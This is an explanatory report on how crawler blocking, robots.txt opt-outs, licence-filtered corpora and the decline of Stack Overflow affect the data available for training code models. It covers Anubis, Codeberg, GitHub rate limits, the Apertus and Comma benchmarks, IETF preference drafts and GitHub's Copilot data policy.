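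A rough calculation shows that crawlers need little computing power to solve the puzzles. Suppose they fetch 2 million pages a day and solve one puzzle of difficulty 5 for every four or five pages. They would solve about 440,000 puzzles a day, which takes 5.3 million hashes a second. If a server core computes 5 million hashes a second (another invented figure), one core could do nearly all of this work, while git.kernel.org uses about 16 to produce the pages. A commenter on Hacker News made the same objection more generally, arguing that ordinary users will tolerate far less work than a professional can do. A defender of Anubis there replied that most crawlers do not keep the cookie, so they have to solve the puzzle repeatedly. Even if they solved one for every page, they would need only about five cores.

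The challenge still turns away two thirds of the requests. If those were for similar pages, serving them would take about 47 cores, more than half of the site's capacity. Some of the rejected requests may have come from people whose browsers could not complete the puzzle, but these figures give the site good reason to keep the challenge.

According to the design note, Iaso meant the puzzle as a placeholder rather than the main defence, to give developers time to find better ways of telling automated browsers from real ones. In an interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Iaso described Anubis as mostly a way of limiting the rate of requests. Iaso writes in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis* that the next version will offer a puzzle that requires a lot of memory as well as processor time. Memory is harder to speed up than simple arithmetic, so this should narrow the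 gap between how fast phones and servers solve the puzzle, though it could also shut out devices with little memory.

### Codeberg's two votes

A German non-profit association runs the code host Codeberg as an alternative to GitHub. Codeberg's projects include the programming language Zig. In July 2026 the association's members voted on two motions about AI. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl, 2026) reported the results the day after voting closed. FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software.

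In the first motion, the association promised not to train generative AI on its users' code or data. The second motion bans projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, according to the new terms quoted by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). It passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions and a turnout of around half the active members.

Many of the association's reasons concern money and computing capacity. Some projects with one developer and almost no users use as much storage and automated testing as the largest community projects on the site. A type of disk drive that once cost Codeberg €700 now costs €3,700. Crawlers add to the load by reading every page, including old versions of files that have not changed and every way of filtering a list of issues. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues also object to AI-written code, arguing that it burdens the volunteers who review contributions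 and strips code of licences that require people to share their changes.

Codeberg will enforce the rule gradually and plans no mass deletion or large-scale automatic scanning. Its informal guidelines say the rule is unlikely to affect projects with an active community or a long history before AI tools. Codeberg discourages small experiments but will likely tolerate them. Projects that AI agents create on their own may have to move to another host.

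A Hacker News commenter who had received the ballot complained about the procedure, not knowing how many of the more than 1,000 members had attended the meeting and how many had only received an email asking them to vote. When users later raised questions in the public ticket, the organisers closed the discussion and sent them to a chat room. In *Codeberg Divides*, the open-source programmer Ronacher (2026) objected to the rule itself. He could not say what percentage of his own recent projects AI had written, and thought "mostly" would be hard to enforce. He thought a code host should be predictable and fairly neutral about the software on it. If the problem is excessive use of resources, he argued, the rules should address that directly.

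Neither vote stops anyone else from training on Codeberg's code. The promise covers only what the association does itself, and the post invites readers to run `git clone`. The second vote may make the site more attractive to collectors. Ryabitsev thinks crawlers want the kernel's history because it is easy to select the part that people wrote before AI tools existed. A host with few AI-written projects would offer some of that advantage for recent code, and such code is less likely to repeat a model's outdated calls. But without systematic checks, a developer could not assume that people wrote everything on Codeberg.

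A smaller host, SourceHut (2026), announced a stricter rule in August that bans new projects from using AI to write any of their original code. Crawlers had caused outages there too, but SourceHut said its reasons were mainly political and ethical. It relies on users' honesty and will not run detection tools.

### Limits on anonymous access at GitHub

In May 2025, GitHub tightened its limits on cloning, downloading single files and using its API without logging in. GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) attributed the change to an increase in scraping. Hugging Face's crawl for the third version of The Stack ended three months after the change and covered 224 million repositories. Part of that crawl may predate the new limits, but they evidently did not prevent collection on a very large scale.

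Rate limits matter more for discussions. A program that collects issues and reviews from GitHub normally uses the API, and GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API* lists a limit of 60 requests an hour without an account and 5,000 with one. At one request per discussion, collecting 50,000 discussions takes about 35 days without an account and ten hours with one. Accounts are free, so the limit is a modest obstacle for a single project, but it is a much larger one for anyone collecting discussions from a million projects.

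GitHub's other restrictions have less to do with training data. Searching code has required a login since 2023, according to GitHub's *Code search now requires login* (2023). In 2026 the company began letting only a repository's administrators and collaborators see the lists of people who had starred or were watching it. GitHub's *Upcoming access restrictions to public API endpoints and UI views* (2026) explained that spammers were using the lists to collect user data. The number of stars, which The Stack uses to choose between copies of a file, remains available. GitHub's *New API endpoint provides privacy-safe star history data* (2026) announced a way to track that number over time.

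In July 2026, the Hacker News user reconnecting posted a thread titled *Is GitHub preparing to go behind a login wall?* Several people replied that issues, pull requests or searches stopped working almost immediately when they were logged out. One could not tell whether GitHub intended this or its servers were unreliable. These reports are anecdotal, and GitHub has announced no general login requirement.

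### What a clone leaves out

All these defences protect servers from resource-intensive requests, but anyone can still clone most of the code behind them. A developer who wants to know how programs call `np.trapezoid` loses almost nothing when git.kernel.org or Codeberg blocks a crawler. The blocks affect collectors who take only web pages, and those collectors can clone the repositories instead.

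Blocking crawlers restricts access to discussions more than to code, because a clone usually leaves out issue threads and code reviews. The Linux kernel is an exception. Its developers review changes by email, and git.kernel.org offers the archives of those mailing lists as Git repositories. Someone who clones both the code and the archives gets the discussion of each change without requesting any web pages. Other hosts could also offer their discussions as clonable copies, which would spare them much of the crawling and give model developers the explanations that The Stack lacks.

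Documentation is often easier to recover than discussions. Many projects keep its source text in the repository and generate web pages from it. For example, NumPy's description of `np.trapezoid` is in the same file as the function, so a clone includes the text but not the finished page. Tutorials and notes that exist only on a website are harder to recover.

### Who bears the cost

Anubis locks out people with text-only browsers, with devices too old to update or with JavaScript turned off. It also keeps pages out of search engines unless the site's administrator makes an exception. Iaso acknowledged these problems and was unhappy with them. Developers will also lose some features. Ryabitsev is turning off functions that use a lot of computing power for anonymous visitors and looking into storing the pages for old commits so the server doesn't have to generate them each time. In 2025, Štetiar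 disabled the view of a file's history for OpenWrt, a project that makes software for routers, and reported in *Future of git.openwrt.org* (2025) that the load returned to normal.

Some people have closed their servers altogether. *Thank you, AI* (2026) announced the end of a public Git server that had run since 2011, and its owner now keeps the code on GitHub and GitLab. worthe-it.co.za's *Saying Goodbye to my Git Server's CGit Frontend* (2026) describes a similar decision, with the public repositories now on SourceHut and Codeberg. The code is still online in both cases, but a few large hosts now control access to more of it.

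Blocking also affects well-behaved crawlers. According to the instructions for Techaro's *anubis*, the program will block smaller crawlers and may hinder useful ones such as the Internet Archive's. Sites can easily refuse a research group that identifies its crawler honestly, while an operator who routes its traffic through household connections may get through. A large company can also pay for accounts, licences and engineers. For a small group without these, a puzzle on every site or a limit of 60 requests an hour can make a study of issue threads impossible.

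## Models trained without the sites that block crawlers

Anubis and rate limits protect a code host's servers regardless of a crawler's purpose. The owners of many other websites object specifically to AI training and use robots.txt to disallow AI crawlers. A model developer who obeys robots.txt loses the text of those sites as training data. How much this reduces the model's performance depends on which sites opt out and whether the same knowledge is available elsewhere.

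### How much of the web opts out

A 2024 audit led by Longpre for the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, examined the websites behind three large training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text had restrictive rules in robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting loss at 5–7% of the tokens in these corpora in April 2024. Nature reported a range of 20–33% from the audit, but that range covers only the most used, highest-quality sources. A corpus could therefore lose a good part of its best text even if its total volume fell only slightly.

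Counts from 2026 also depend heavily on the choice of sites. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September, covers 11,100 of the world's most popular sites. Of these, 12.7% blocked at least one AI crawler by name and another 27.2% blocked all bots, for a total of 39.9%. Zyte sells web-scraping services, including tools for avoiding website bans, so it has a commercial interest in showing that ordinary crawling fails, but anyone can check a robots.txt file. Zyte concedes that a rule against all bots may be much older than the argument about AI, so the 12.7% is the better measure of objections to AI. That share was 64% among newspapers.

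Ordinary sites opt out much less often. In October 2026, Lawenda collected the rules of 3.4 million sites under the national domains of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These rates are probably too low, because the list of sites came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in training corpora. Sites that block Common Crawl's crawler tend not to appear on it. A random sample of registered Slovak domains suggested that the list missed about a third of that country's opt-outs.

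Many of the site owners had never made a decision about AI. Default settings at web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. The opt-out was present on 60–95% of a company's sites when the company applied it by default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on themselves.

A single large company could therefore change these figures quickly. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for very many websites, has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. It blocks the crawlers' requests in its own network, so a count of robots.txt files misses these blocks. That month Cloudflare also announced a trial of "pay per crawl", which lets sites charge crawlers for access.

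### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues, who work at the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zürich, measured what a model loses when its developer respects opt-outs. They trained pairs of models that differed only in their data and called the difference in score the data compliance gap:

gap = score with the opted-out sites − score without them

They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages taken from Common Crawl. They made a second version by removing the pages of every site whose robots.txt, as of January 2025, blocked AI crawlers on a list of eleven or blocked crawlers in general. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

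On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained with the opted-out sites averaged 42.5 and the model trained without them averaged 42.8. This difference is almost certainly noise. It comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. On the other nine tests, the model trained with the sites averaged 41.4 and the model trained without them averaged 41.1.

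Some of the tests could hardly have detected a loss. CommonsenseQA questions have five answer choices, so guessing gets about 20% right, and the two models scored 20.8% and 20.2%. Overall, the results are good evidence against a large loss of general knowledge at this scale, but weaker evidence against a small one.

Fan and colleagues also tested what would happen if every news publisher opted out. They removed the sites of 1,158 publishers, about another 4% of the tokens, and the average was 42.6.

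#### Where the losses appeared

The model trained without the opted-out sites did noticeably worse on two parts of Pinocchio, a test of factual knowledge. One part covers facts from tables, lists and databases, and the other covers statements altered to mislead a model. The first part is somewhat relevant to programming, because reference documentation consists largely of lists of functions and parameters. However, Pinocchio takes its structured facts from Wikipedia, so it is only a weak substitute for a test on documentation.

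Leaving out sites that block crawlers also reduced medical knowledge. In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without these sites and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding nine medical sites that block crawlers to this stage raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a set of questions from biomedical research, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on Pinocchio's health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. In a shorter version of the experiment, with 100 billion tokens in total, the PubMedQA score did not improve.

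Adding back blocked news sites or blocked mathematics and science sites had no consistent effect. The medical sites may have stood out partly because they supplied more text, about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 billion from the mathematics and science sites and 1 billion from the news sites.

The mathematics and science group is the part of the experiment closest to programming. It included stackexchange.com, which hosts many of Stack Overflow's sister sites, and mathworks.com, the site of the company that makes the programming language MATLAB. The only matching test, SciQ, covers scientific facts at school and introductory college level. The score was 90.0 whether or not the training data included the sites. Fan and colleagues warn that their models were too small to reliably test mathematical and scientific reasoning.

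#### Republished copies

Some of a site's text stays in the corpus after the site is removed. Fan and colleagues found that documents sharing a 50-word passage with The New York Times made up 0.354% of the corpus before the filter and 0.267% after it. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. Facts about the news also appear in many places besides copied articles, which probably explains why the models did so well without any newspapers.

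Programmers' answers had less of this protection. The share of documents that matched stackexchange.com fell further, from 0.539% to 0.348%, and most of the remaining matches were passages that an answer had quoted from somewhere else, such as a remark by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, rather than copies of answers. If a fix for an obscure error appears in only one answer on one site, a block on that site can remove the fix from the training data.

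### What the experiment leaves open for code

None of the ten general tests requires a model to write a program, and FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages, not the code repositories from which code models learn much of their programming. The experiment therefore does not show whether opt-outs damage a model's knowledge of programming libraries, though it gives some reason to expect that they do little damage to its general abilities.

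An average loss of 8% could be harmless or serious for a library, depending on which examples disappear. In the invented corpus with 1,000 calls to `np.trapz` and 50 to its new name, `np.trapezoid`, opt-outs that removed 8% of the calls would remove 84. If 80 of those used the old name and four used the new one, the new name's share would stay at 4.8%. If 54 used the old name and 30 used the new one, the new name's share would fall to 2.1%.

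The usual way of respecting opt-outs makes the second outcome more likely. Common Crawl obeys a site's rules on each visit but keeps pages it collected earlier. Suppose a documentation site began to block crawlers in early 2024. The archive would still have its pages about `np.trapz` but would never get the one about `np.trapezoid`, which NumPy introduced that June. Fan and colleagues removed the old pages along with the new ones, so their experiment does not measure this effect. A developer who applies opt-outs only to new crawls loses less text than they did, but the remaining text is older.

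### Programming scores under stricter rules

Two families of models offer some evidence on code because their developers followed strict rules about data and then tested programming.

#### Apertus and retroactive opt-outs

EPFL, ETH Zürich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre developed Apertus in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025). The team checked the robots.txt files, as of January 2025, of the websites that supplied the most text, one million in English and one million in other languages. It then removed blocked pages from crawls going back to 2013, which eliminated about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. If a site's robots.txt file was unavailable, the team kept the site's pages.

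For code, the team used permissively licensed files from the first two versions of The Stack, along with GitHub issues. Both versions predate `np.trapezoid`, so its absence is due to the age of the datasets rather than the opt-outs.

The scores below are for versions trained to follow instructions. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems with automatic tests. Here a model gets ten attempts at each HumanEval problem and solves it if any of them passes, but it gets only one attempt at each MBPP problem.

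| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 73.0% | 47.0% |
| Apertus 8B | 67.0% | 36.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 69.0% | 41.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 65.2% | 32.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 89.7% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% | 60.6% |

Apertus scores far below the Llama models, whose developer, Meta, does not publish their training data, but the whole difference can't be attributed to the opt-outs. The OLMo 2 models, whose developers did not apply opt-outs retroactively, score slightly lower than Apertus, although the larger one has fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus 70B. SmolLM3, which has only 3 billion parameters and public training data that includes The Stack v2, scores higher than all four Apertus and OLMo 2 models. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the other models had additional reinforcement learning, which improves programming,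 while Apertus had not yet had it. The models differ in so many ways that their scores can't be used to measure the effect of the missing websites.

#### Comma and open licences

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of text that was in the public domain or under an open licence. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

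Selecting data by licence can keep some material that would be lost by following crawler rules. Fan and colleagues dropped stackexchange.com because of its robots.txt. Kandpal and colleagues could include the whole Stack Exchange network because its users' posts carry a licence that allows reuse and the Internet Archive holds copies of the database. Those posts made up 13.5% of the training mix for the smaller run, slightly more than source code at 13.0%. Discussions from GitHub added 6.1%. Comma's training data therefore included plenty of written explanation, although some Stack Exchange sites have nothing to do with programming.

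Kandpal and colleagues compared Comma with models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens but not limited to openly licensed data. Both tests allowed ten attempts, so the MBPP scores cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

| Model | Training tokens | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma 1T | 1 trillion | 36.5% | 35.5% |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 27.6% | 33.9% |
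| LLaMA 7B | 1 trillion | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| Comma 2T | 2 trillion | 44.2% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeekLLM 7B | 2 trillion | 43.1% | 43.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 26.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 94.5% | 67.5% |

OpenLLaMA was the strongest of the five rivals at 1 trillion tokens on both tests. Comma beat it by about nine points on HumanEval but less than two on MBPP. At 2 trillion tokens, Comma and DeepSeekLLM were roughly level. The comparison shows that a model can learn basic programming about as well from openly licensed text as from unrestricted text, given the same amount of training. Comma's mix was unusually rich in code and technical discussion, which probably explains much of its advantage. Comma did worse than most of its rivals on everyday common sense, which its sources cover poorly.

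The licence rule causes a larger loss of data. After filtering, the collection contains roughly 460 billion distinct tokens, so even the smaller run had to repeat most of its sources. The larger run used some of them up to 16 times. Qwen3's scores suggest how much a bigger training budget can add, although Qwen3 is also newer.

Neither model family provides a controlled test of how opt-outs affect code models. That would require training two models that differ only in whether their data included blocked documentation and discussion sites, then testing both on recently changed libraries. BigCode's small experiment made a similar comparison, but it varied the licences of code files rather than the websites included. HumanEval and MBPP cannot show how well models use recently changed libraries, because both benchmarks date from 2021 and mostly require basic Python.

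### The dispute over opt-out standards

A robots.txt rule applies to a crawler regardless of how its operator uses the pages. Site owners who want to opt out of AI training therefore have to list every crawler that might collect training data, and new ones keep appearing. In Lawenda's data, between 20% and 42% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers had listed only one company's crawlers.

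The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a way for sites to name uses instead of crawlers. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), in its August 2026 draft, defines two uses: training a generative model and search. A site that wanted to appear in search results but not in training data would publish `train-ai=n, search=y`. If a page comes with conflicting statements, the stricter one normally applies.

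Following these preferences would be voluntary, and the draft carries a notice that the working group has not agreed on its contents. The group's charter, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement and set a target of August 2026 for finishing the vocabulary. The preferences could still have legal force, because European Union law allows text and data mining unless the rightholder has objected in a machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect such objections.

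Publishers want control over more than training because they also worry about AI products that answer readers' questions without sending them to the original page. EDRLab, which follows the IETF AI Preferences Working Group's talks from the publishing side, expects most publishers to allow search. It regrets that the group has spent so much time on search and set aside the term "AI-input", which would cover giving a page to a model at the moment of use. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences Working Group Materials*, the group had removed many contentious terms by March 2026. Some participants feared that sites would disappear from search results if they refused training.

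The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes much of this work. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, the EFF's Tori Noble accepted that AI crawlers can slow sites down or take them offline, and that some sites cannot afford better equipment. But journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive rely on automated access too, and Noble argued that the proposals would give site owners a veto over their work. She was most critical of a second IETF group, Web Bot Auth, which is developing a way for crawlers to prove their identity cryptographically. Sites could use it to block abusive crawlers, but also to admit only crawlers that pay.

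In Lawenda's study, between 18% and 53% of the sites that opted out by naming crawlers also blocked Common Crawl's crawler, which serves researchers as well as AI developers. These blocks harmed the study's own research by causing its list to miss a third of the Slovak opt-outs.

This also favors the narrower of the two IETF proposals. A site that could refuse training alone would have less reason to block an archive, provided it trusted AI developers to comply. The working group has not agreed on how far to protect such uses explicitly. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that one participant wanted to keep academic research and accessibility as examples, to reassure cautious libraries and universities. Another objected that such exceptions went beyond the group's charter. The August draft names no exceptions and leaves the decision to whoever receives the preference.

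For programming, the missing "AI-input" term may matter as much as the training term. Under the August draft, a documentation site can refuse to let developers train models on its pages, but it has no standard way to state whether a coding agent may read them during a task.

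## The collapse of public questions on Stack Overflow

While opt-outs keep existing pages out of training data, programmers have also almost stopped posting new questions on Stack Overflow. They asked 969 in September 2026, down from 207,169 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) takes both figures from the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public tool for querying the site's database.

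### The monthly count

| Month | New questions | Average change per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 | |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 | −0.6% |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | −7.0% |
| December 2025 | 4,166 | −11.4% |
| September 2026 | 969 | −15.0% |

The percentages are rough, partly because people probably ask fewer questions over the December holidays, but the decline has clearly accelerated. It may now be levelling off because so few questions are left. The tool listed 808 questions for October 1–24, 2026, a rate that would give about 1,040 for the whole month.

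The tool counts only questions that still exist. When a user or moderator deletes one, the count falls for the month it was asked. For July 2026, the news site PPC Land reported 1,442 questions, and *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个*, from the Chinese site Huxiu (2026), gave 1,304 in mid-August. By late October the count was down to 1,175, 19% below PPC Land's figure. Recent months therefore look too high next to older ones, because people have had years to delete the older questions. Cornelißen concludes that the real decline has probably been even steeper. October's apparent rise over September may also disappear as people delete more questions.

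In an earlier post, Stack Overflow objected to a widely shared graph of its declining traffic because the company had changed how it measured visits. That objection doesn't apply to a count of questions.

Stack Overflow was still receiving well over 10,000 questions a month when NumPy 2.0 introduced `np.trapezoid` in June 2024. In December 2025, when NumPy 2.4 removed `np.trapz`, the site received about 4,000 across all programming topics. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) covered 467 technologies. September's questions, divided evenly among them, would come to about two per technology.

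### What ChatGPT changed

The decline began long before ChatGPT. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates its start to about 2014, and the monthly number of new questions had nearly halved by November 2022. Many programmers blame the site's culture, in which volunteers quickly closed questions as duplicates and could be harsh with beginners. Huxiu reports that almost half of new users had their questions closed or marked down. The site's success probably contributed too, because a programmer who finds an answer among its more than 24 million questions has no need to ask again. These explanations fit a slow decline better than a sudden one.

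*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's contribution to the decline by comparing Stack Overflow with four sites whose users had less opportunity or reason to switch to ChatGPT. The Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault served programmers in countries where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow covered university and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

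Their method, called difference-in-differences, treats the change on the comparison sites as an estimate of what would have happened to Stack Overflow without ChatGPT. Suppose posts fell by 10% on the comparison sites and by 32.5% on Stack Overflow (both numbers are invented). Stack Overflow would then have 67.5 posts for every 90 expected, or 75%, so the method would attribute a 25% reduction to ChatGPT. The full calculation fits this equation to weekly data from January 2022 to May 2023:

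log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × treated

"Treated" is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. The site effect accounts for permanent differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for events that affect all the sites, such as holidays. The estimated β was −0.163, meaning that ChatGPT reduced posts by an average of 15% (1 − e^−0.163) over the 25 weeks after its release. The effect grew as more people started using ChatGPT, reaching about 25% by the end of April 2023.

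Those figures combine questions and answers. For questions alone, the average reduction was 10%, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But some users of the comparison sites were surely using ChatGPT too, which would make the method underestimate ChatGPT's effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore treat 25% as a lower bound. They got similar results when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites.

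Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and estimated a similar fall, of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. They found no such fall in Reddit's communities for software developers, which suggests that programmers had lost interest in asking for this kind of help but not in talking to one another online.

The monthly number of questions has fallen by 99% since ChatGPT's release, but the controlled comparison covers only the first six months, and no comparable estimate exists for most of the collapse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend the comparison because capable models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics. After that, the comparison sites could no longer show what would have happened without AI.

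Indirect evidence for later years suggests the same. The share of developers in Stack Overflow's surveys who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to the company's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The decline in questions probably also reinforces itself, because people are less likely to get a quick answer on a site with fewer visitors.

### Which questions disappeared

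If AI tools caused the later decline, the questions that models answer best should have disappeared first. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, using more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. They sampled 30 questions a day, 54,600 in all, and had an AI model label each as basic, intermediate or advanced.

Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The code in the questions also became more complex. Topics that were popular before ChatGPT lost share to rare ones. Han and colleagues found no similar shift between topics from 2019 to 2022, which strengthens the case that AI tools caused the later one.

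These are shares of a shrinking total, so they can make hard questions seem to be increasing in number. The calculation below applies them to the monthly counts for the whole site. The result is approximate because the difficulty analysis covers only Python questions.

| | November 2022 | December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic questions | about 36,500 | about 280 | −99% |
| Advanced questions | about 16,400 | about 2,200 | −86% |

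Advanced questions have therefore declined less than basic ones, but they have still mostly disappeared. The monthly total has since fallen by another 77%.

Questions about new problems matter most for models whose training data is out of date. Neha Sharma and Simin Li found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Many of them combined specialised subjects in new ways. Questions about a function that a library has just renamed are also novel, so programmers may have kept posting them at first. By 2026, however, even a large share of the total would be only a few hundred questions a month.

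### Whether the experts left first

Stack Overflow also needs people who can answer questions. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 of its contributors over 17 months. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that those with high reputation scores, which members earn mainly when others vote for their posts, withdrew at an accelerating rate. In InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Ching attributes this to experts feeling less recognised once AI can instantly produce answers that look expert.

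Loss of recognition may have driven experts away, but having fewer questions to answer could have done so on its own. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest a related reason, that answers get less attention when fewer people visit the site.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison sites, posts fell by about 15% among people who had posted more than 100 times, about 22% among those who had posted between 1 and 100 times, and 8% among first-time posters. These figures do not show experts leaving first. The study is hard to compare directly with Ching's, which followed individuals and grouped them by reputation, because it counted posts and grouped posters by experience. Both studies found that skilled members contributed less, but it is uncertain whether they left faster than everyone else.

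### What a thread teaches

Suppose a programmer upgrades to NumPy 2.4 and an old script stops working. The programmer posts a question with the error message and the line that calls `np.trapz`, and adds that reinstalling NumPy didn't help. Someone answers that the function is now called `np.trapezoid`. A third person objects that the new name fails in NumPy 1.26, so the answerer adds a version check. A repository would usually contain only the corrected code.

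Cornelißen worries that models will lack this kind of material for new frameworks and versions, and leaves open whether documentation and code can make up for it. Most parts of the invented thread have at least a partial substitute.

| Part of the thread | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | Running old code on the new version | Some changes cause no error |
| Failed attempt | A coding agent's record of its own attempts | The record is usually private |
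| Correction | Issue threads and code reviews | They deal more with bugs in a library than with mistakes in using it |
| Version concerned | Release notes and lists of required versions | Maintainers don't document every change |

#### Issue trackers

Issue trackers resemble Stack Overflow most closely, because people there also describe problems and correct one another. But they too may be losing some of this discussion. *Coding Alone?* (2026), a large study of GitHub users, found a weaker link than before between how much code people produced and how much they took part in public discussion. This is not a collapse like Stack Overflow's, and exchanges between people who had not worked together before declined less. Still, growth in public code no longer implies matching growth in public explanation, and issues remain harder to collect than code.

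#### Running the code

When NumPy renames a function, a coding agent can read about the change in the official documentation. For many errors, a model developer could also automatically reproduce most of the information in a Stack Overflow thread. The developer would install NumPy 1.26 and 2.4, run thousands of old scripts under both versions and keep those that fail only under the new one. A model would then try to repair each script until its tests passed. For each successful repair, the developer would save the error message, any failed attempts, the correction and the two version numbers. This works for any library the developer can install, however few people have asked about it.

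Automatic runs work less well when a change causes no error, as with the new default in `np.linalg.lstsq`. Running both versions would show that the answers differ, but not which one suits the user's data. Someone who knew what the result should be could ask why it had changed, and an expert could explain. Automatic runs also miss faults that appear only on unusual hardware or with a particular company's online service.

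OpenAI's models improved fastest at predicting code in 2026, when Stack Overflow was receiving hardly any new questions, so general programming ability does not seem to need a steady supply of them. The disappearance of public threads is most likely to matter for silent changes and problems in unusual settings, which hardly affect a model's average loss.

### Private conversations as training data

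Developers now ask coding assistants many of the questions they would once have posted on Stack Overflow. In the site's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. A conversation with an assistant can contain an error message, several failed attempts and the fix that worked, but nobody else can find it through a search engine. The company that runs the assistant usually stores the conversation and may train on it if its terms allow.

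GitHub changed those terms for Copilot in March 2026. Since 24 April, it has used data from people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train its models unless they opt out. The data can include:

- what the user types and the code that the model receives with it
- suggestions that the user accepts or changes
- the code around the cursor, along with comments and documentation that the user writes
- file names and the structure of the repository
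- ratings of Copilot's suggestions

The policy exempts the Business and Enterprise plans and any repository that an enterprise owns. According to heise online's *Only with opt-out*, it also exempts students and teachers with free Pro plans. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub collect this data for product improvement do not need to do so again.

GitHub promises not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning in storage. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, Copilot processes some of the code there, and GitHub may train on that code unless the user has opted out.

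GitHub may share the data with companies in its corporate group, including its owner, Microsoft, but promises not to share it with independent AI developers. A competitor or a university group can train on an old Stack Overflow thread but has no access to these conversations.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2024, arguing that a popular assistant reduces the supply of public data while giving its owner private data that competitors can't use. GitHub's policy fits that description, though other companies with popular assistants can collect their own records. Model developers without a widely used assistant, such as academic groups, are the most exposed to the loss of public threads.

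#### Whether the records are good training data

GitHub had already trained on conversations from Microsoft's employees. It reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages, but gave no figures. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of whether code is correct. In NumPy 2.3, for example, `np.trapz` still works and only prints a warning, so a programmer might accept a suggestion to call it. Training on that acceptance would reinforce the outdated name.

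Other people can object to an answer in a public thread, sometimes years later. Cornelißen points out that readers could see the date of a Stack Overflow answer and any comment that it no longer worked from a certain version onward. In a private conversation, the user is normally the only person who can notice a mistake. This lack of outside correction is probably a bigger weakness of private conversation records than any shortage of them.

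### Paid licences and bulk downloads

Stack Overflow's archive remains valuable, and the company sells AI developers access to its questions and answers through a product called Stack Data Licensing. Han and colleagues note that OpenAI partnered with the company in 2024 to use its content in GPT models.

Users had already released their posts under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse the text if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. For years, the company also published the whole database as bulk downloads. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Internet Archive copies for their study, and Kandpal and colleagues used them for the Common Pile. Since much of the text is available elsewhere, paying customers presumably pay mostly for convenient, up-to-date access and clearer terms.

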